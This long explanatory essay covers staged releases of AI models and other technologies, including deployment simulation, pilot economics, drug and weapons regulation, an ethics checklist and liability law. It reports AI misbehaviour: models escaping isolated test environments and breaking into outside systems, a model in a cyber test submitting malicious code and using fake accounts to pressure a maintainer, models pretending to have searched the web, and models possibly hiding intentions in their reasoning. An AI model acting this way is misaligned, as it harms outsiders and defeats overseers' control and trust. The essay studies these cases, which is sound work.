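The simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one, as judged by the statistical measure the researchers had chosen in advance. This is partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved at much the same rate as its predecessor in many categories. The simulation was more useful for problems whose rates changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which problems these will be, so it can't use the simulation for those and the old rate for everything else.

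The advantage over difficult prompts is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before releasing GPT-5.4, then improved their method and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected errors in the figures they were comparing against. The final difference was barely statistically significant, and they don't treat it as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The pre-release forecasts showed no significant advantage.

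The method made tests harder to recognise. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. That is a large improvement on tests that the model identified almost every time, and it is probably the best argument for the method. But the detector was GPT-5.2, and a more capable model might detect smaller differences.

A simulation of this kind might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Ordinary conversations would have contained plenty of prompts that encourage flattery, so testers would not have had to invent any, though they would still have had to look for flattery in the replies. Williams and colleagues also run an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. They believe it would have found the one important new kind in the period they studied, which was that models, beginning with GPT-5.1,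 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something.

### What the rehearsal can't catch

That same behaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking, produced their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulator and the live product rather than from changes in what people asked. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

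A model that acts on other systems is especially hard to simulate. A coding assistant may read files, run programs and send data across a network. If the unreleased model does this on live systems, the test could cause the harm it is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the systems' responses, and gave it copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. When a model compared real and simulated work, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without these materials and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

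Rare failures are still easy to miss. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Even when a failure appears, somebody has to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times, so with about 700,000 real conversations they could rule out only new problems with a rate above about 0.003%. That is nearly seven times the limit given by the rule of three.

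The simulation also depends on old conversations, which won't include requests for things the previous model couldn't do. Because the new model writes only one reply to each conversation, the test can miss harm that develops over several weeks of exchanges between a person and a model. Some kinds of deception are visible only in the model's written reasoning, so graders could also miss them if the model learned to hide its intentions there.

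Outside researchers usually can't get a company's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when the cases are old or unrepresentative. Predictions based on WildChat were still right about 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

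### The same model in different products

A company can test a model carefully and still not know how a product built on it will behave. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *B* is the behaviour people encounter, *M* is the model, *S* is the surrounding software and instructions, and *C* is the context, including who uses the product and who supervises it.

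In one hypothetical example, two medical products use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and displays the answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone can't show which product is safer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 widely used tests and found that none measured whether an answer helped the user check it. They then gave three models four different sets of instructions and had people grade 180 of the resulting conversations. Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check its answers rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2 when it was instructed to do so. GPT-4o scored 0.33 whatever its instructions. So a company can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

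The experiment was small, with about 15 conversations for each pairing of a model and a set of instructions. The argument from the formula also proves only that a test of *M* alone can't fully determine *B*. Such a test may still predict *B* fairly well, much as a driver's record in one car helps predict how that person will drive another. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence of this, since even WildChat's old conversations, with different users, predicted current problems better than chance.

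Deployment simulation answers part of the objection, because it tests the model on real users' messages in something close to the real product. But Williams and colleagues' main experiments covered only ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not business accounts or products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can't know in advance how all those companies will set up their products, so each company needs to test its own.

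*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests an assistant in simulation. AI models play customers with problems such as a missing bank card, while the simulator intercepts the assistant's requests to the bank's systems and returns invented but consistent results. For four versions of an assistant that Nubank had already used with real customers, scores in simulation and in real use were closely correlated. However, four versions are very few for measuring a correlation, and two of the paper's contributors work for the company that makes the simulator.

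Nubank's later tests with real customers provide stronger evidence. The bank used simulations to choose improved versions, then gave them to some customers while others kept the old one. One new version raised the share of cases that customers resolved without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. A later change of model, which the bank chose after more than 16,000 simulated conversations, raised it by another 8.8 points.

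Nubank needed the simulation only to identify which versions were worth trying on customers, not to predict those numbers. The live comparison then measured the effect. Ranking versions is a more modest use of a trial than forecasting a failure rate, and probably more reliable, because a flaw in the simulator that affects every version equally won't change their order.

### Which failures a trial can reach

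A small trial will usually reveal a failure that is common, shows up quickly and occurs under ordinary conditions, provided somebody is measuring it. CrowdStrike's faulty update and GPT-4o's flattery were both failures of this kind. As a rough guide, if a failure occurs in 3 of every *n* cases, a trial of *n* cases has about a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Extrapolation can predict failures that are too rare to appear in the trial if a milder or more frequent form does appear. A model's small chance of giving a harmful answer is one example. Serious car crashes may be another, if they have the same causes as minor ones. The forecast will be rough, and it holds only while users and conditions stay much the same. Before relying on it, a developer should ask why the frequent problem would predict the rare one. Data on minor scrapes, for example, would reveal little about a software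 fault that sends a car through a red light at full speed.

Neither approach can reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the trial. Waymo's record includes no driving in snow, but the company can fix that by testing where it snows. No small trial can show what happens when a million heat pumps start together or a whole population takes an antibiotic for years. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what an AI model would do once it could defeat its developers, and a small trial can't show that either. A larger trial under the same conditions would make people more confident, but it would provide no more evidence about these failures.

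## Do stages slow development or speed it?

A trial that includes cold winters, ordinary installers and difficult customers takes longer than one that leaves them out. Any stage delays the date when everybody can first buy a product but may bring forward the date when they can rely on it, so whether stages slow development depends on which date matters. Stages can also change the pace of a whole field, because rivals react to what a developer releases or holds back.

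Suppose two firms finish the same heating controller in October. One installs it in 100,000 homes at once, discovers in January that it leaves some of them freezing, and spends 14 months replacing a part in every house, so its customers don't all have a reliable controller until 17 months after the launch. The other firm installs it in 5,000 homes over the winter, fixes the fault over the summer and sells to everyone the next October. Its customers wait a year, but they get a reliable controller five months sooner than the first firm's customers. If there had been no fault, the second firm would have lost most of a year's sales without any benefit from waiting.

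### When a pilot is worth the wait

Suppose a product has a 15% chance of being unsafe, and releasing it earns its developer $100 million if it is safe but costs the developer $400 million if it is unsafe. Immediate release is worth $25 million on average (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400).

A pilot takes time, which lowers the value of a safe product to, say, $90 million. If the pilot catches a share *c* of unsafe products, and the developer abandons those at no further cost, the average value in millions is

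0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 400 × (1 − *c*) = 16.5 + 60*c*

This is more than 25 if *c* is above about 14%, so even a fairly poor pilot is worth running. But if rivals win customers during the wait, a safe product might be worth only $70 million. The average then falls to −0.5 + 60*c*, and the pilot has to catch about 43% of unsafe products to be worth running.

False alarms also increase the share of unsafe products a pilot must catch to be better than immediate release. If the pilot wrongly stops one safe product in ten, it has to catch about 27% of the unsafe ones, even without rivals. If only 2% of products are unsafe, a pilot with that false alarm rate is worse than immediate release even if it catches every unsafe product. The pilot is then worth $88.2 million, while immediate release is worth $90 million.

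These are the developer's own gains and losses. When a rival wins the developer's customers, they still get a product, so society loses less than the developer does. Society may also bear harm that the developer doesn't pay for. Again assuming no rivals, if the developer bore only $100 million of the $400 million loss, it would run the pilot only if the pilot caught at least 57% of unsafe products.

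### Whether waiting teaches anything

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that society should adopt a powerful new technology gradually. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster. The new one may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals this, and some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

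yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

Here *μ* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

Suppose these are 20%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to 1%. A sector that would gain $2 million a year and lose $100 million if stuck should adopt at once, because its expected loss is only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year. A sector that would gain the same but lose $500 million should wait. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely, and after ten such years *μ* has fallen to about 8%. The second sector's expected loss is then about $2 million a year, so it can adopt too. Adoption therefore spreads from safer uses to riskier ones, and typically speeds up.

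Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly. If a sector can't stop using a dangerous technology, the damage grows each year as the technology improves. If people discount future losses at 5% a year, damage that starts at $1 million a year and grows by 2% a year is equivalent to losing about $33 million today. If it grows by 3%, the figure is $50 million. Firms that don't bear all of this damage will adopt the technology too soon.

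*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model, evidence arrives over time even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans thinks that people usually have to use AI to learn about its harms. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists his examples, including misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, which are hard to assess before people use AI in real markets. Waiting then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harm. The case for speed is stronger still if people can reverse the adoption.

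Another hypothetical product shows how these assumptions change the answer. It would be useful for ten years, and each year of use would bring $10 million in benefits if it is harmless or do $30 million of damage if it is harmful. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, so each year of use before anyone knows whether it is costs $2 million on average. The table gives the average total in millions of dollars.

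| How people learn, and what they can do | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| A year of laboratory research reveals any harm, and they can withdraw the product | 61 | 63 |
| Only a year of use reveals any harm, and they can withdraw the product | 61 | 54 |
| Only use reveals any harm, and they can't withdraw the product | −20 | −18 |

The first two rows differ only in how people learn, and that difference reverses the choice. If nobody can withdraw the product, never releasing it is better, with a value of 0.

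Gans's argument supports early use more than wide use. If 5% of customers could reveal the harm in a year, releasing to them first would be worth about $62.9 million, more than either option in the second row. In a 2024 commentary in Business & Finance, Gans proposes small experiments while people can still limit the damage. A small release won't reveal harms that appear only when a whole population uses the product, such as antibiotic resistance. In those cases a regulator has to either allow wide use or remain ignorant of the harm, and the most important factor is how easily it could withdraw the product.

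### Weapons that started too early

The US Department of Defense's fast track for new weapons, the middle tier of acquisition, gives programmes five years to build a prototype or begin fielding a weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the fast track between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. For most hardware, "immature" means level 6 or lower on the technology readiness scale, and some of these technologies were at level 3 or 4.

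Many of these programmes saved little or no time. Of eight still on the fast track, seven have technologies that need more work before troops can use them. Two hypersonic missile programmes have delayed their next phase by at least a year. A programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines has left the fast track but expects to need another seven years, for a total of 14, compared with an average of just over 12 for the department's largest programmes. The Army didn't list the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the vehicle joined the fast track, and several of them were immature.

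By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered the fast track with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. GAO sees growing evidence that the fast track is not delivering usable weapons faster. It recommended that programmes start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, so it was probably easier to build than a hypersonic missile. Requiring technologies to be mature before a programme starts also makes the programme look faster, because its measured length leaves out the years spent maturing them. Soldiers still wait through those years, but a small team can usually do the work more cheaply than a full programme that has already hired its engineers and fixed its schedule.

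GAO blames long delays partly on the Pentagon's traditional, rigid sequence of stages, in which officials fix every requirement years in advance. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. GAO prefers a first version with only the essential functions, which engineers then improve in short cycles with advice from users. If a technology isn't ready, it can wait for a later version. This form of staged release can bring the first delivery forward, but 14 of the 23 fast-track programmes GAO asked had no plans for such a first version.

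### Drugs that arrived late

If developers skip a weapon's tests, it may not work, and they have to do the skipped work anyway. An effective drug, by contrast, already works while it is being tested, so patients who can't get it yet lose that benefit. Wildavsky thought people overlook these victims of caution.

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug works before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman examined the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

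The law probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of about six in the United States and about three in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, regulation roughly halved it.

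Later studies help to separate the effects of slow decisions from those of demanding requirements. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which the agency used to hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe cost at most about 56,000 years. Patients gained mainly because applications spent less time waiting, and companies still had to run the trials.

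But deadlines can make reviewers hurry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. They were also more likely to need a serious new warning.

Since 2012 the FDA has given companies intensive advice on promising drugs for serious diseases. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (2022), Amitabh Chandra and colleagues found that this shortened the late stages of development by 23%, with no sign that the drugs were less safe. During the Covid-19 pandemic, vaccine developers kept their large trials but overlapped stages that normally follow one another. The US government risked wasting money by paying for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

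Lowering the standard of evidence has more mixed results. The FDA can approve a cancer drug early on evidence such as tumour shrinkage, on condition that the company later shows that patients benefit. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 such approvals with more than five years of follow-up and found that only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in later trials. Early approval gave some patients a useful drug years sooner, but it also led others to take drugs that may not have helped them.

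The right standard also depends on what happens to people while they wait, so a single standard can be too strict for one disease and too lax for another. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. The researchers calculated that the best figure was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

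### What stricter rules have cost OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. In August it had reported that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The changes came after OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

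OpenAI now handles models in three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research takes place without internet access. Staff then use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's messages and source code. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release.

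In September, during the research stage, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

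Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A successor came out the month after the planned release, so the public may not have waited much longer for a new model. The September halt and the two-week pause in August together lasted less than four weeks, although some research took longer to resume. These delays are short compared with those of a drug trial, but long for a company that releases several models a year.

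The pauses may also have cost OpenAI less than they would cost another company, because a company that can't serve all its customers loses fewer sales by holding back a new product. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users were straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

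Testing is likely to take up a growing share of development time as AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a project needs nine months of building and three of testing. If AI makes building three times as fast, the project takes six months, and half of that is testing. Even instant building would save only three more months. Developers who want to go faster will increasingly benefit more from speeding up tests than from speeding up building, but they will also be more tempted to skip the tests.

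### Whether one release spurs another

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Google had shown a similar system, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. ChatGPT's success evidently changed Google's willingness to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

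Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch might push others to speed up, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the model more quietly. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, so their forecast can't be tested and remains informed opinion.

These cases are good evidence that releases can move rivals' launch dates, but weaker evidence that releases speed up research, because a company can launch sooner by testing less. But a public success attracts investment, which probably speeds up research over a few years.

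Releasing in stages doesn't remove competitive pressure. When a developer announces a restricted model, rivals learn what is possible even if they can't use it. GPT-2's staged release didn't stop two graduates from publishing a similar model before OpenAI released the full version. A long series of small releases may even remind rivals more often to keep up.

The pressure can also affect a company's written rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to rivals' releases. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Even so, a single careless company could lead others to relax their standards.

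The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested in August that commercial pressure might soon end OpenAI's restraint. That hadn't happened by late September, when OpenAI paused training again and gave up a planned launch. But according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind.

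### What a developer can do alone

A developer can reduce the delay and lost revenue from its own stages without anyone's permission. It can hire more testers, run separate tests at the same time and let paying customers join the pilot. It can also leave an unready function out of the first version, as GAO advises, or prepare the next stage before the results are in, as the vaccine makers did, if it is willing to discard that work. Running a pilot is in the developer's own interest when catching faults saves more money than it loses from customers going to rivals.

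Agreement between companies matters when a pilot is worth running if every company waits but not if only one does. For the $100 million product, this is true of pilots that catch between 14% and 43% of unsafe versions. Suppose the pilot catches 30% and two companies face the same choice. The table shows the average value of each choice to one company, in millions of dollars.

| The company's choice | The rival runs a pilot | The rival releases at once |
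|---|---|---|
| Run a pilot | 34.5 | 17.5 |
| Release at once, no bonus for being first | 25 | 25 |
| Release at once, a safe product earns 20 more for being first | 42 | 25 |

Both companies do better if both run pilots than if neither does. If being first brings no bonus, each only needs to be confident that the other will run a pilot, and a public promise might be enough. With a bonus of $20 million, each would gain by breaking the promise, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. On these numbers, a company gains by breaking the promise when being first adds more than about $11 million.

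Leading AI companies probably face a large bonus. Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, but Siddiqui notes that agreement with rivals may be difficult. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" and calls for mandatory national rules as well as voluntary standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly combines joint action by the companies with government measures that change their incentives. Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's shared limits are both based on this reasoning. Governments may have to be involved anyway, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

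An agreement removes only the loss of customers to rivals. On these numbers, a pilot that catches just 10% of unsafe products isn't worth running even when every company runs one, and the developers would do better to spend the time improving the test.

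## Who answers for harm at each stage?

A pilot protects later customers partly by letting earlier ones run into the faults. If a faulty update harms 1 user in 200 and the company stops the rollout at 10,000 of its million users, about 50 people have already suffered harm. Many of them may not know they took part in a test.

When a company can learn about a risk only by putting its product into use, its errors harm the public. In *Society as a laboratory* (1994), the sociologists Krohn and Weyer regard the people exposed to such risks as the subjects of an experiment. Scientists have an unusual freedom to be wrong, which Krohn and Weyer trace to royal privileges of the 17th century. That freedom depends on failed experiments being reversible, easy to stop or too small to matter outside the laboratory. Krohn and Weyer conclude that society must redistribute responsibility for experiments that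 expose the public to risk, but they don't propose laws to do this.

One case is dioxin, an extremely poisonous by-product in some weedkillers of the 1950s. After workers developed a severe skin disease, the German manufacturer Boehringer found a safer production process, and in 1957 it warned the other makers. The American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it, and production by the old method increased. The knowledge came from harm to workers, but it protected only people whose employers used it.

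In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error rather than the ship's Aegis combat system. Krohn and Weyer reply that a badly designed link between crew and machine is also a human error, made by designers who lacked data on how crews behave in real combat. It is easy to blame the operators while people are still learning how a technology fails.

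The word "experiment" isn't much use if it covers every new product. Krohn and Weyer reserve it for cases that combine hypotheses about what will happen, a situation where the results can be observed, and organised research. A careful staged release has all three. A developer that forecasts failures and monitors each stage is therefore more plainly experimenting on people than one that does neither, though it also treats them better.

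### Sixteen conditions

Medical researchers usually need a person's informed consent. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher van de Poel explains why that rule doesn't transfer well to new technologies. A developer often can't identify everyone its product might affect. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto something that benefits millions. The information people would need to give informed consent also may not exist yet.

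Van de Poel grouped the requirements of three codes for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code, under the broader principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's choices and being fair. He then adapted them to technologies whose risks nobody fully knows. Conditions 1 to 7 in the table concern avoiding harm, 8 and 9 doing good, 10 to 13 respecting people's choices, and 14 to 16 fairness.

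The table applies them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. In June 2026 OpenAI first offered it to about 20 customers that the US government had approved. The facts come from *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (ABC News, 2026) and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

| | Condition, in short | GPT-5.6 Sol's first stage |
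|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try other reasonable ways to learn first | Largely met: OpenAI spent 700,000 hours of processor time looking for weaknesses |
| 2 | Monitor risks and protect privacy | Partly: a larger model reviewed risky conversations, which has a privacy cost |
| 3 | Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Able, since OpenAI hosted the model |
| 4 | Contain risks as far as is reasonable | Largely met: few customers, with safeguards |
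| 5 | Scale up deliberately | Partly: OpenAI planned steps, but only weeks apart |
| 6 | Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Met at this size |
| 7 | Don't weaken society's ability to recover | Unclear: the model could help defenders or attackers |
| 8 | Reasonably expect a social benefit | Met: it could help people repair software |
| 9 | Divide responsibilities clearly | Weak: OpenAI supplied names and the government gave "feedback" |
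| 10 | Inform the people exposed | Customers knew; other people had only public announcements |
| 11 | Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Partly: elected leaders' officials approved customers, without published criteria |
| 12 | Let the people exposed influence the experiment | Possible for customers, hardly for anyone else |
| 13 | Let them withdraw | Possible for customers only |
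| 14 | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they benefit | Depends on whether poorly defended organisations get the repairs |
| 15 | Share hazards and benefits fairly | Doubtful: chosen companies benefited first, while the hazard was wider |
| 16 | Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | Difficult: nobody can make stolen secrets private again |

The preview does well on most of the conditions about limiting harm and worse on those about outsiders. The 20 customers could read the terms and leave, but someone whose hospital was broken into with the model's help could do neither. Van de Poel lets collective approval stand in for individual consent, but he recognises that a majority could then sacrifice a few people for its own benefit. Conditions 12 to 16 are meant to prevent that.

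He treats each condition as a moral duty that a stronger moral reason can override, so a poor score on one or two needn't rule out a release. For example, if a model can repair dangerous flaws, delaying its release may leave people exposed to attack.

Companies can improve condition 9 fairly easily. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code for general-purpose AI has developers assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangement works. Developers must also give the people in these jobs enough money, information and computing power. This helps identify who inside a company should have acted, but it doesn't divide responsibility among the company, its customers and a government that approves them.

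### A gate for 150 litres of water

British researchers had to pass a gate that covered some of these conditions before they could spray water over an empty field. Their project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. Cressey's *Canceled* describes the planned field test, in which the team would pump 150 litres of water through a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon. The engineers mainly wanted to see how the balloon and its tether moved in the wind.

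The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), would not release the test until the team had passed a stage gate. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its five requirements in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The team had to:

- identify the risks and keep them acceptable
- comply with regulations
- explain the project's nature and purpose clearly
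- describe possible applications and effects, with a way to review them
- find ways to understand what the public and other interested groups thought

According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an independent panel judged the answers and advised the research councils on whether the test should proceed and on what conditions. Slides published by the National Academies list the panel's members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three requirements, and EPSRC postponed the test in 2011.

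The team cancelled the balloon launch in May 2012. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, the project's leader, Matt Watson, gives three reasons. No international rules existed for this kind of research. Two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar delivery technology before the project began, but the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the work. Finally, discussing both problems properly would take so long that the results would be of little use to the project.

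Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team and one of the two patent applicants, said that EPSRC had never given permission and that the researchers were tired of waiting. He denied planning to profit from the patent, and Cressey reports no suggestion that anyone acted improperly.

SPICE shows that a review gate can hold back a trial even when the trial is almost harmless. Watson found it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment". The objections were about what the test might lead to and who would control it, and measuring the water could not settle them. The team also faced outside judges and a funder that could refuse, unlike an AI company applying its own threshold.

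The delay had a drawback, though. Hunt argued that a country might one day try to cool the climate without anyone's agreement, and that researchers should understand the technology before then. The loss was fairly small, because the computer modelling continued and the engineers tested kites instead. If a gate blocked the only way to learn about an urgent danger, the panel and the funder would have to answer for that too.

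### A test that reached strangers

A software test can reach strangers without anyone planning it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases only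 an alert person had prevented it.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, which was common practice for such tests. It admitted it hadn't reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI notified the people affected, published its findings, and began adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

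Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test such models safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic later did its own investigation. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, while running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

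The fault was partly in the model as well as in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulated environment and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

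Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more such failures, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. An outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The Record reports that incidents like these have raised questions about liability and what testers must disclose.

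The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In July that was probably AISI, which could have restricted the internet connection. Anthropic could have made the model less willing to attack, but that is much harder. The maintainer had no part in the test and could only keep refusing. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which puts the first duty on the tester.

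### What the law does with knowledge gained in stages

Since 1985, people in the EU have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A revised directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

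According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable if the agent injures someone, even if the company wasn't at fault, but not if the agent only loses someone's money. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes. The directive also covers damage to private property and to data that people don't use for work.

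A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anywhere, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. If the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through software updates, the standard also includes knowledge that becomes available during that time.

Suppose the heating firm's first 5,000 controllers have a fault that starts fires, and nobody could have discovered it when the controllers went on sale in October. The first families to lose their homes may get nothing from the firm. If the firm's monitoring reveals the fault in January, the firm can't use the defence for controllers it sells in February. It probably can't use the defence for a March fire in a home with one of the original controllers either, because it could have sent an update.

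Each stage therefore weakens the developer's defence that a defect was undiscoverable, which is a good reason to require developers to monitor closely. But the earliest victims have the weakest claim, even though everyone else learned from what happened to them. Countries can reduce this unfairness by limiting the defence. Under the older rules, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it at all. Removing the defence comes closer to van de Poel's sixteenth condition, but a company that must pay for undiscoverable defects may decide not to release some useful products.

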